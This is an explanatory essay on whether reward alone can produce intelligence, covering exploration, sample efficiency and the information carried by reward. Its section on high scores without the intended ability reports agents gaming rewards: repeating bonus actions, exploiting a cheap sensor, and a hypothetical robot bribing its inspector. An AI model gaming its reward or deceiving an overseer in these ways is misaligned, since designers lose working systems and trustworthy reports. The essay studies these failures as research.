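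This is good evidence that a simple reward can produce tool use and teamwork. The opponents were a large part of the reason, because each new strategy made the other team's old one inadequate. However, the agents didn't need perception in the ordinary sense, since they received the positions and sizes of visible objects directly. The designers had also built in the actions of grabbing and locking. The skills transferred only modestly to the separate tests of memory, navigation and construction that Baker and colleagues gave the agents. On several of these, agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster or did better than agents that started from scratch.

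In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a much wider range of games. Their DeepMind system, XLand, generated three-dimensional worlds and goals such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent got a reward of 1 at each step when its current goal was met. It eventually earned at least some reward on every test level that a human could solve, including versions of capture the flag, which it had never played. When it did not know what to do, it often experimented until something worked. It also learned simple tool use and cooperation.

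XLand is weaker evidence for the pebble argument than hide-and-seek is, because its agent learned from a huge number of goals rather than one. Stooke and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks did not succeed, and that they needed a training process that kept changing the tasks as the agent improved. Their results fit the idea that learning to achieve many goals requires general abilities, which is also the situation Richens and colleagues' theorem describes.

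### High scores without the intended ability

Reward hacking, in which agents earn reward without doing what their designers wanted, is the most direct evidence that easier routes to reward exist. But a case of reward hacking refutes the demand claim only if the agent earns a high reward in a rich environment.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), Metoyer trained agents on two small grid worlds, using a reward that resembles the squirrel's hunger. In one world, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned up to 1 for finishing, and less if it finished slowly. It also earned reward for relieving three "needs": to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew until the agent relieved it. The agent's total drive was the sum of the squares of its needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the reward for relieving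 needs was the amount by which the drive fell.

An agent can't earn more than 0.75 from this reward, however long it plays. If its drive rises by 0.2 and it then relieves the increase, it loses 0.2 and gains it back. To test whether this limit prevents agents from exploiting the reward, Metoyer gave some of them a button that reset all their needs to zero.

| | Runs that solved the task without the button | Runs that solved the task with the button |
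|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Key, door and ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

These agents do not refute the demand claim, because they did not earn a high reward. In the first task, the agents with the button earned about 0.7 on average, while an agent that pressed it once or twice and then solved the task could earn at least 1.46. Their choices were also close to random. Metoyer concludes that PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed to learn the task, which is a safer description than saying that it learned to press the button. The result counts against the learning conjecture, at least for this algorithm, because adding one action stopped it from learning a task it could otherwise learn.

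Metoyer wrote down predictions in advance, and the results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses. One was that agents would keep pressing the button even if each press carried a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer expected only 3 of 20 runs to solve the task, but all 20 did. Another was that agents in the second task would repeatedly pick up the key to relieve the same need. Metoyer expected this in 12 of 20 runs when needs grew fastest, but by the end of training it happened in none. Metoyer also expected agents to learn faster when needs kept growing, but they didn't. Their speed seems to have come from the one-off rewards for grasping the key and opening the door.

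This last failure limits the comparison with a hungry squirrel. A need to open doors is a hint about how to solve the task, whereas hunger gives no hint about how to find nuts. The reward here is also for a fall in hunger, whereas the squirrel's is for a low level of hunger. If a squirrel's reward at every step were minus its hunger, and it could remove all its hunger by pressing a button with no penalty, pressing the button would be a perfect policy and the squirrel would need no other ability.

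Another condition in the same study is closer to the pebble collector. Metoyer gave agents a fixed bonus every time they picked up the key or performed certain other actions. In all 20 runs the agents exploited this by repeating the actions, with about 297 pick-ups per game. They earned about 77 from the bonuses, while finishing the task was worth at most 1. Metoyer also describes a 2026 experiment by Hilda Adwubi Osei in a simulated cleaning task. The agent exploited a cheap sensor to get nearly the maximum reward, and never achieved what the designer wanted.

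These agents did earn high rewards by easier routes, but in tiny worlds. Silver and colleagues could say that a richer world would demand more abilities. It might, but it would also contain more shortcuts, like the box-riding that the seekers discovered. Having a computer choose the reward doesn't necessarily help either. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a follow-up to Metoyer's study, used automated searches to select a reward and then retrained agents on it with a free reset button. The selected reward was also vulnerable to a shortcut.

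The best reply in defense of the hypothesis is that finding a shortcut to reward can itself take intelligence. A dishwashing robot that gets its reward by bribing its inspector needs social skill, even if it never washes a plate. Reward hacking is therefore better evidence about whether a reward requires a particular ability than about whether it requires intelligence of some kind.

### Whether the environment does the explaining

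If a squirrel needs many abilities to feed itself in a forest and almost none under a bird feeder, then the forest seems to explain its intelligence better than its hunger does. Silver and colleagues discuss this under the question "Which environment?" They accept that the friends, teachers, tools and libraries people encounter shape their abilities. But they consider the question of which objective could give rise to all forms of intelligence more profound, and they add that human brains develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. Comparing cultures is a weak test of whether the environment matters, because every human culture contains language, tools and other people.

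"Reward Is Enough" suggests that the choice of reward signal may not matter much, because the natural world is so complex that even a seemingly innocuous reward may demand intelligence. This strengthens the objection, because if changing the reward makes little difference and changing the environment makes a large one, then the environment explains why some agents need more intelligence than others. In hide-and-seek, for example, fewer of the six strategies emerged when Baker and colleagues kept the same reward but varied the play area less from game to game.

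Reward is still necessary, since a reward of zero demands no abilities in any forest. But the presence of a reward doesn't explain why one forest demands many abilities and another demands few, just as the presence of oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and its neighbour didn't.

The word "environment" also covers more than it seems to, because Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of it. A squirrel's "rich environment" therefore includes paws and teeth that evolution shaped for handling nuts, and hunger is supposed to be enough to produce the squirrel's abilities only within that environment. TechTalks notes that a robot's limbs and cameras likewise contain prior knowledge about its task, and that people designed kitchens around human bodies.

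### Tests of the robustness claim

Testing the robustness claim requires comparing different rewards in the same environment, which Baker and colleagues did on a small scale. They compared their hide-and-seek agents with agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, and found that hide-and-seek led to skills far more relevant to humans. On several of their ability tests, the hide-and-seek agents also learned faster or did better than the novelty-seeking agents, though again not by much. These results count somewhat against the claim, because two simple rewards produced noticeably different skills.

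Metoyer found larger differences in the grid world with the key and the door, where all the agents also got a reward for reaching the goal. Agents with an added reward for seeing new views solved the task in 17 of 20 runs. Agents whose added reward came from a slowly growing need to explore solved it in 11 of 20. When that need grew four times as fast and its reward had six times the weight, no runs succeeded. All three added rewards were for exploring, so the details of the reward greatly affected what the agents learned.

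However, both experiments measured what agents learned, not which abilities they needed to earn the rewards, and neither environment was very rich. Researchers could run a better test in XLand by training separate agents, each on a single goal, until they did well at it, and then measuring how quickly each one learned the same set of unfamiliar games. Stooke and colleagues trained their agents on many goals, so their results can't show whether any one of those goals would have been enough.

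## Finding rewards that are rare

An agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. Some rewards are easy to find by chance. A pebble collector will soon pick up a pebble, and AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, so one side won even when both moved at random. Other rewards come only after a long run of correct actions, and an agent may keep trying without ever discovering that they exist. Researchers call this the exploration problem. It threatens the learning conjecture but not the demand claim, which doesn't depend on learning.

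### A lock with 20 choices

Suppose a hoard of nuts lies at the end of a route through the treetops with 20 forks. At each fork, one branch leads to the next fork and the other leads down to the ground, where the squirrel has to start again. The squirrel gets a reward of 1 for reaching the hoard and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this kind of environment a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses one to explain why exploring at random can be disastrous rather than just slow.

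A squirrel that picks branches at random makes all 20 choices correctly with probability (1/2)²⁰, so it needs about 1.05 million attempts on average. Attempts average only about two moves, because most end on the ground early, but the total is still about 2.1 million moves. Each extra fork doubles the number of attempts, so 40 forks would take about 1.1 trillion. Until the squirrel first reaches the hoard, every branch has given it a reward of 0, so nothing it has experienced gives it a reason to prefer one branch to another.

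### A bonus for the unfamiliar

One remedy is a novelty bonus, a small extra reward for doing something unfamiliar. Let the bonus for taking a branch be 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the squirrel has already taken it. An untried branch earns a bonus of 1, and a branch tried once earns 0.71. On each attempt, the squirrel follows the route it knows of with the highest total bonus.

1. At the first fork, both branches are worth 1. The squirrel goes left and ends up on the ground.
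2. On its second attempt, left is worth 0.71 and right is still worth 1, so it goes right and reaches the second fork. It tries the left branch there and ends up on the ground again.
3. On its third attempt, going left at the first fork would earn 0.71 and end the attempt. Going right also earns 0.71, but then the squirrel can take the untried branch at the second fork, for a total of 1.71. It goes right twice and reaches the third fork.

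The same comparison favours returning to the furthest known fork every time. The squirrel therefore makes at most one mistake per fork and finds the hoard within 21 attempts, or 230 moves. Each extra fork adds at most one attempt instead of doubling the number. The bonus alone guides the squirrel until it finds the nuts.

The bonus works so well here because a wrong choice has an immediate result. Suppose both branches at every fork led to further forks, so that the route could end at any of 1,048,576 twigs, only one of which holds nuts. All the twigs are equally unfamiliar, so the bonus only stops the squirrel from visiting the same one twice, and the squirrel would still need about 524,000 attempts on average.

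### When every view is new

To count its visits, the squirrel must also recognise a fork when it returns. Suppose it can see 30 leaves at each fork, and the wind turns each leaf one way or the other. A single fork then has more than a billion possible views. The squirrel almost never sees the same view twice, so the ground and every branch keep their full bonus.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced a substitute called a pseudo-count. The agent trains a model to estimate how likely each view is, and checks how much the estimate changes after it sees a view once more:

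pseudo-count = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Here p is the probability before and p′ the probability after. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1, as if the agent had seen the view once. If it rises from 0.01 to only 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. A fork can therefore get a high pseudo-count even when the exact view is new, if the model has learned to ignore leaves. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) extended the method to neural network models.

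Another method, random network distillation, trains one neural network to copy the output of a second network whose settings are random and fixed. The copy is poor for unfamiliar observations, so its error can serve as the bonus. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested this on combination locks with random noise in the observations. On the longer locks, the standard algorithm PPO never received any reward, while PPO with the bonus succeeded after a large number of attempts.

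These methods depend on the model ignoring the right things, and even a perfect novelty seeker can explore badly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may ring some day. When the agent starts the machine, it can either learn whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark, or keep a display that responds to buttons with partly random digits and colours. They prove that over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises a pseudo-count bonus chooses the display, although the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Some rewards for gaining information avoid this mistake, at least when the agent has only finitely many possibilities to consider.

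A more specialised algorithm can do better if its assumptions hold. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents one called HOMER, which assumes that a small number of hidden situations produce all the observations. It learns to group observations that have the same causes and effects. In an experiment, HOMER learned to open a lock with 100 steps and 10 actions at each, where random play has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of finding the best reward and small rewards steer the agent the wrong way. However, the billions of views in a forest may not come from a few hidden situations.

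### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration because the player must complete a long, specific sequence of actions before earning any reward. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player has to go down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, go down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to a key. DeepMind's early deep reinforcement learning system, DQN, scored 0 after 200 million frames. Pseudo-counts, a type of novelty bonus, then helped agents reach many more of the game's 24 rooms, and other novelty bonuses raised scores further.

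*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) proposes two reasons why such agents still failed. An agent may forget how to get back to a promising place once it has used up the bonuses on the way there. It may also fail to get back because it keeps experimenting as it travels. If the treetop squirrel makes a wrong turn at 5% of forks, it reaches the 20th fork on 38% of its attempts and the 100th on less than 1%.

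The Go-Explore algorithm separates returning to a known situation from exploring beyond it. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, picks one, and restores the game to that point. It then takes random actions from there and adds any new situations to the archive. To avoid storing every frame, it shrinks the screen to a coarse picture, so that similar frames count as the same situation. Once it has found high-scoring sequences of moves, a second phase trains a policy to imitate and improve on them while random disturbances interfere with its actions.

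| Montezuma's Revenge | Score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore without knowledge of the game | 43,791 |
| Human record | 1.2 million |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 |

The knowledge in the last row is the room number, the player's coordinates, the level and the keys the player holds, which together define what counts as a new situation. Adding this knowledge raised the score about fortyfold. An earlier version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), averaged 43,763 points without such knowledge and 666,474 with it.

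Saving states also helps a great deal. If the treetop squirrel could restart from any fork it had reached, it would need at most 40 moves instead of 230. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, which can save and restore states, and they also built a version that uses a learned policy to return to earlier states. But the results in the table come from an agent that, unlike a squirrel, could jump back to any state it had already reached.

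Go-Explore also solved a simulated robotics task in which an arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for succeeding. Neither PPO nor an agent with a count-based bonus got any reward in a billion frames, although the agent with the bonus used the same description of the situation as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. The method again relied on saved states and on a description that people designed for the task.

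### NetHack and Minecraft

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game that ends for good when the character dies. Winning takes tens of thousands of moves, and each game generates a new dungeon, so a recording of one successful game is little use in the next. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written programs beat deep reinforcement learning by a wide margin, and that no entry came close to winning the game. The programmers had supplied the knowledge of monsters, food and tactics that the learning agents had to discover.

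NetHack also illustrates a problem with counting situations, because its screen includes a turn counter that makes every observation in a game unique. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff et al., 2022) found that several successful exploration methods depended on counting situations within each game, which works in NetHack-like tasks only if someone chooses which parts of the screen to count. The paper's method instead learned features that reflect what the agent can control.

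Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) introduced a different kind of bonus in *Motif*. They asked a language model which of two game messages described the better event, and turned its preferences into a reward. Agents trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained only on the score itself. The bonus carried human knowledge, because the language model was trained on human writing.

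In Minecraft, collecting a diamond requires a long series of preparations, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Nature, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described the first agent to do this from scratch, without human recordings. Their algorithm, Dreamer, learns a model of the game and trains its policy on sequences of events that the model predicts. It used no saved states or novelty bonus, though a small term in its training objective kept its actions varied.

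But Dreamer had other rewards to guide it to diamonds. In each game, it received a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of 12 milestones, including a log, a furnace and finally a diamond. The experimenters also made blocks break faster and let it craft an item with a single action. Milestones make a combination lock much easier to solve. If the squirrel gets a nut after every fifth fork and reliably repeats what has worked, the lock with 20 choices becomes four locks with 5 choices each, and random play needs only 4 × 32 = 128 attempts on average.

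Silver and colleagues accept that rewards along the way are important, writing that in long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". Hunger provides such feedback, because a squirrel feels a little better after finding even one nut, whereas a single reward for a diamond provides none until the agent has one. Dreamer's milestones are also a list of steps that people already knew were useful, so its success supports the claim that reward can be enough when someone has already identified the steps to reward.

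### ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026

A newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzle games with no instructions and no stated goal, and the only reward is for finishing a level. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers aimed for levels, apart from some easy opening ones, that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries. The score also penalises wasted moves, so an agent that takes 100 actions on a level where a good human player took 10 gets 1% for that level. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%.

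By November, ARC Prize listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The highest scores depend on software that preserves a model's reasoning from one move to the next. On the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra has 70.3% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had earlier described a similar effect with an older model. ARC Prize's testers found that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

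These scores came from models that began with knowledge from pretraining and could form and test guesses about the rules, not from a novelty bonus. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a language model running on a single graphics processor that scored 75.56 on a contest leaderboard with "no learned exploration policy". It kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. These results are strong evidence that AI systems can now explore unfamiliar games efficiently, but weak evidence that an agent could learn to do so from reward alone.

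Keeping a record of what has been tried also worked surprisingly well on an early version of the benchmark. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) built an agent that learns nothing in the usual sense. It records each screen and the actions it has tried there, then heads for the nearest untried action, much as the treetop squirrel does. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels. They had to hide the bar that displays the remaining steps, because otherwise the agent would treat the same situation as new whenever the bar changed, and their method still failed on levels with very many possible states. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) likewise argues that an agent can reach solutions to all 25 public games without intelligent exploration, though the official scores come from separate, harder games.

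### When pursuing the goal gets in the way

Frequent rewards can also mislead an agent. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gets more reward the closer it comes to a coffee machine. If the machine is behind a wall, the robot may get stuck in a dead end beside it, because reaching the door on the far side of the room requires moving away from the machine. Researchers call such rewards deceptive.

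Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who also co-authored the Go-Explore work, made deception the basis of a general argument in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They argue that ambitious goals usually require stepping stones that don't resemble the goal, so a search that keeps only what looks like progress will discard them. They tested this with simulated robots in mazes, using an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly selected and altered the robots' controllers. When the algorithm selected robots that ended up closest to the exit, it solved the harder maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which ignores the exit and selects robots that end up somewhere new, solved it in 39 of 40.

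The result depends on the maze being closed. A robot that keeps looking for new places in a closed maze must eventually come across the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, the robots could wander off into endless empty space, and novelty search lost nearly all its advantage. Lehman and Stanley also defined novelty as a new final position, which happens to be the right thing to vary in a maze. A squirrel could keep doing new things with a nut forever, such as rolling it in different directions, without getting any closer to opening it.

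Lehman and Stanley's argument concerns how to search, and does not show that a finished agent should ignore reward. A robot that perfectly maximised its total reward would walk away from the coffee machine to reach the door, because that would bring more reward in the long run. So deception does not refute the demand claim, but it is a serious problem for the learning conjecture. An agent that improves its reward a little at a time can stop improving far short of the best policy, and making the reward more frequent can make this worse.

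### Whether a novelty bonus is part of the reward

Silver and colleagues consider whether a reward signal might contain too little information to learn from. They reply that an effective agent may use "additional experiential signals", such as estimates of future reward, predictions of observations, and watching other agents. These would help the treetop squirrel to different degrees. Its estimates of future reward all stay at 0 until it first reaches the hoard. Predicting where each branch leads would help if the squirrel also had some reason to try new branches. Watching another squirrel reach the hoard would let it get there in one attempt, but the other squirrel must have found it somehow.

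A footnote in their paper also allows the agent an internal reward that differs from its designer's goal, as long as it serves that goal. This sensible allowance covers novelty bonuses. Squirrels with some curiosity may well eat better than squirrels with none, and natural selection could have made them curious for that reason.

The allowance makes it harder to say what a failure would show. If the bonus counts as part of the reward, relief from hunger was not enough for the treetop squirrel, and the claim is now that relief from hunger plus a curiosity bonus is enough. If a defender may add another bonus after every failure, no failure can refute the claim. If the bonus instead counts as part of the learning method, relief from hunger remains the only reward, but a defender can blame every failure on the method, just as someone who claims that something exists can blame every failure to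 find it on the search.

Exploration failures can count against the learning conjecture if its defenders specify in advance what the exploration bonus is, what counts as a new situation, and whether the agent may restore saved states. A bonus for unfamiliar situations is simple and isn't defined in terms of any particular ability, so it meets the same conditions as relief from hunger. It would be fair to count it as a success if an agent with that bonus and no special description of its environment developed general intelligence, and as a failure if the agent spent its life watching random digits on a display.

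Running the same agent with the bonus alone would also help. Rudakov and colleagues note that curiosity-driven agents have explored Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game. If agents developed much the same abilities with and without the outside reward, the bonus and the environment would explain those abilities, and the outside reward would explain only what the agents used them for. Silver and colleagues could still say that some reward was enough, but no longer that the squirrel's intelligence came from its hunger.

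## How much experience learning from reward takes

An agent that has found a reward still has to work out which of its actions led to it and when they will lead to it again. A method that eventually learns this may need more experience than any animal gets in its lifetime. The learning conjecture is about what powerful agents will do "in practice", so it depends heavily on sample efficiency.

### What a lower bound rules out

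Theorists usually start with environments small enough to write out as a table. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the horizon, or number of steps in an episode. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and it has to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of episodes it needs to do this reliably is about

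N = SAH³/ε²

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a squirrel with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, getting within 1 point of the best total takes about 20 × 4 × 1,000 = 80,000 episodes. Getting within half a point takes four times as many.

This formula is both an upper and a lower bound. Known algorithms need no more than about this many episodes in any environment of that size, and every possible algorithm, including those not yet invented, needs at least about this many in some environment of that size. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) proves lower bounds of this kind with a family of environments designed to be hard. The general idea is to hide one slightly better choice among many that look alike. The agent has to test them all, and small differences take many tests to detect. For instance, it takes on the order of 10,000 tosses to tell a fair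 coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time.

The H³ makes long episodes look worse than they are. Longer episodes offer more total reward, so staying within 1 point of the best becomes a stricter demand. If we cap the total at 1 however long the episode lasts, the number of episodes need grow only logarithmically with the horizon, as *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) proved. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) adds that the known lower bound in this setting, about SA/ε², is the same as for problems that last a single step. (A long episode still takes longer to live through.)

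The number of states is a bigger obstacle, because every yes-or-no detail doubles it. A squirrel that treated each view of 30 wind-blown leaves as a separate state would need about 430 billion episodes to reach an error of 0.1, even with the total reward capped at 1. Continuous measurements have a similar effect. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) gives a lower bound on the order of 1/ε^(d+2) samples for estimating values within ε in environments with no further structure, where d is the number of measurements that describe a state. For an error of 0.1, that is about 10,000 samples with two measurements and a trillion with ten.

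### When values follow a simple formula

No sensible agent treats every arrangement of leaves as a new world. It looks for features that matter, such as the number of nuts within reach and the number of hawks in view. Suppose the value of each action, meaning the total reward that follows if the squirrel acts as well as possible afterwards, is exactly

value = 2 × nuts − 5 × hawks

If the squirrel knows which features matter, it only has to learn the weights 2 and −5. This might take only a few trials, no matter how many states the forest has.

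Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that the number of trials an agent needs can grow exponentially with either the number of features or the horizon, whichever gives the smaller figure. This holds even if the agent has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state as often as it likes.

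The difficulty is that the squirrel observes only rewards, not values. The value of an action depends on acting well afterwards, which the squirrel has not yet learned to do. In the environments Weisz and colleagues constructed, each state offers a huge number of actions whose features have almost nothing in common. One action is best, and trying any other gives almost no information about which one it is. By the last step, the best action's advantage is exponentially small, and random variation in the final rewards hides it.

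Slightly different assumptions make the problem easy again. If the value of every policy, not just the best one, is a weighted sum of the features, known algorithms need only a polynomial number of trials. If nothing in the environment is random, an earlier algorithm makes a suboptimal choice at most once per feature, however many episodes it plays. Nobody knows which of these assumptions, if any, holds in a natural environment such as a forest.

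Worst-case bounds don't settle how much experience a squirrel needs in practice, because a forest isn't designed to be hard to learn. One oak is much like another, and what worked yesterday usually works today. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* reports that this kind of structure can reduce the extra experience needed because of the number of states and actions, though the 1/ε² factor remains.

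The theorems also don't contradict "Reward Is Enough", which grants that learning fails in some constructed environments. They refute the stronger claim that some algorithm learns efficiently from reward in every rich environment. To learn quickly, an agent has to start with assumptions that suit its world. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of learning depends on these "inductive biases", but an agent can't get its first ones from its own rewards.

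### From 38 days of Atari to two hours

The early successes of deep reinforcement learning took enormous amounts of practice. In 2015, DQN learned each Atari game from 200 million frames, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts to 38.5 days of non-stop play. The professional tester who set the human scores had about two hours to practise. Later systems trained on as many as 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play. According to the review, that is longer than Atari games had existed, so no human record can have taken that long.

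Other games have taken even more experience to learn. AlphaZero played 21 million games in training, which would take a professional 11,500 years at five games a day, as Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 from tens of thousands of human years of play, according to Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) in *Bigger, Better, Faster*.

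Since 2020, researchers have measured sample efficiency with a benchmark called Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or 111 minutes of play. Its score in each game is

(agent − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, random play scores 0 and the human tester scored 30. The agent in *DyMoDreamer* (2025) scored 6.4, or 21% of the human score.

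An early method reached a median of only 14% across the games. In 2021, Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero reached 109%. It learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead before each move. Ye and colleagues found that rewards, and estimates based on them, gave too little information to train this model, so they also trained it to predict an internal summary of the next screen, a list of at least a few hundred numbers. They compared each prediction with the summary of the screen that actually followed.

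Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, BBF, learns more from each experience by training on it repeatedly, and it does not use look-ahead. BBF updates its network eight times per action, whereas DQN did so once every four actions. This much repetition makes a network overfit to its earliest experiences, so BBF periodically resets part of its network and relearns from stored play. BBF also learns to predict its own future internal states, and it performed substantially worse without this.

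Progress since then has been uneven. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) has the highest median in the table below. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) introduced TWISTER, which set a record among agents that learn a model but don't search ahead. The last row and the figures for BBF come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

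| Agent | Play per game | Mean, % of human | Median, % of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 38.5 days | 220 | 96 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 194 | 109 |
| BBF (2023) | 2 hours | 225 | 92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2 hours | 243 | 129 |
| TWISTER (2025) | 2 hours | 162 | 77 |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 2 hours | 157 | 71 |
| Stabilised Q-learning (2026) | 2 hours | 180 | 105 |

Agents with high average scores still fall short of the human score in many games. The 2026 agent in the last row beat it in 14 of the 26 games, and BBF did so in 12. Several agents score 0 in Freeway, because random play almost never gets the chicken across the road within the time allowed. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the benchmark also leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory. They trained five BBF networks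 together, using about eight times as much computing, and raised the score, averaged over the middle half of results, from 0.84 to 0.96 of human level. A single network of similar size did worse than the original and used 14 times as much computing, so extra computing doesn't always make up for a lack of experience.

Even so, EfficientZero improved greatly on DQN, roughly matching its performance with one five-hundredth of the play. It also started from a random network, whereas the human tester already knew what a road was. The designers adjusted their methods over many runs on the same 26 games, and the two hours don't include that experience. But BBF doesn't seem to depend much on that tuning. Schwarzer and colleagues found that their design choices generally helped even more on 29 other Atari games.

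Agents have also begun to learn efficiently in more varied worlds. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025), Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues trained an agent on Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game that requires exploration and long-term planning. After a million steps, it earned 67.4% of the possible reward, compared with 65.0% for human players.

Some claims of efficiency depend on what counts as experience. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained one model on about two hours of recorded play from each of the 26 games. Policies trained only inside this model reached a median of 77% of an expert's performance. But the recordings came from expert agents that had learned from hundreds of millions of interactions. Kim explains that recordings of random play would have missed the later stages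 of the more complex games.

### How much a single reward can teach

Information theory gives another reason to expect reward to teach slowly. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and learns only whether it passed or failed. On average, the result carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where H now stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and not for the horizon. When p is 0.5, the result carries 1 bit. When p is 0.01, it carries about 0.08 bits, because the agent nearly always fails and learns little from failing again.

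A guessing game illustrates the difference. Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 1,024. If they tell you the number, you get 10 bits at once. If they say only "right" or "wrong", on average the first answer gives you about 0.01 bits and you need about 512 guesses. If they say "higher" or "lower", you can halve the range each time and finish in about 10 guesses. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested a similar memory task in 60 small training runs, and the results fitted the theory.

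The contrast is starker for language models, because most of their training is pretraining, in which they learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token shows the model the correct answer, which supplies −log₂ p bits of information if the model had given it a probability of p. Dwarkesh Patel, in a post for his podcast, imagines an untrained model that gives "blue" a probability of 0.001% as the next word after "The sky is". Seeing the word supplies about 16.6 bits. If the model instead had to guess words and hear whether they were right, each guess would supply about 0.00018 bits on average, about 92,000 times less.

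In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated that each token of text gives a model about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. A model that learns from reward may have to write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it finds out whether its answer was right, so it gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. On long tasks, it could get less than 1 bit per million tokens.

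Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* put the gap at about a thousandfold for episodes of thousands of tokens. If reward supplies so little information, a model shouldn't need to change much to store it. To test this, the researchers froze a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained a small add-on with about 3 million. On mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, the add-on learned as well as the full model did. Training on 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems supplied at most 320,000 bits. By the same reckoning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with reward, received at most 5.3 million bits. Ord's rough figures for GPT-4, 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each, give 30 trillion bits. The add-on's success fits the information argument, but it would also make sense if the model had already learned most of the mathematics before the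 reward training.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models typically needed 10,000 times more computing for reward training to improve as much as they did with 100 times more computing when answering. These figures are for computing and don't directly measure how much experience the models needed.

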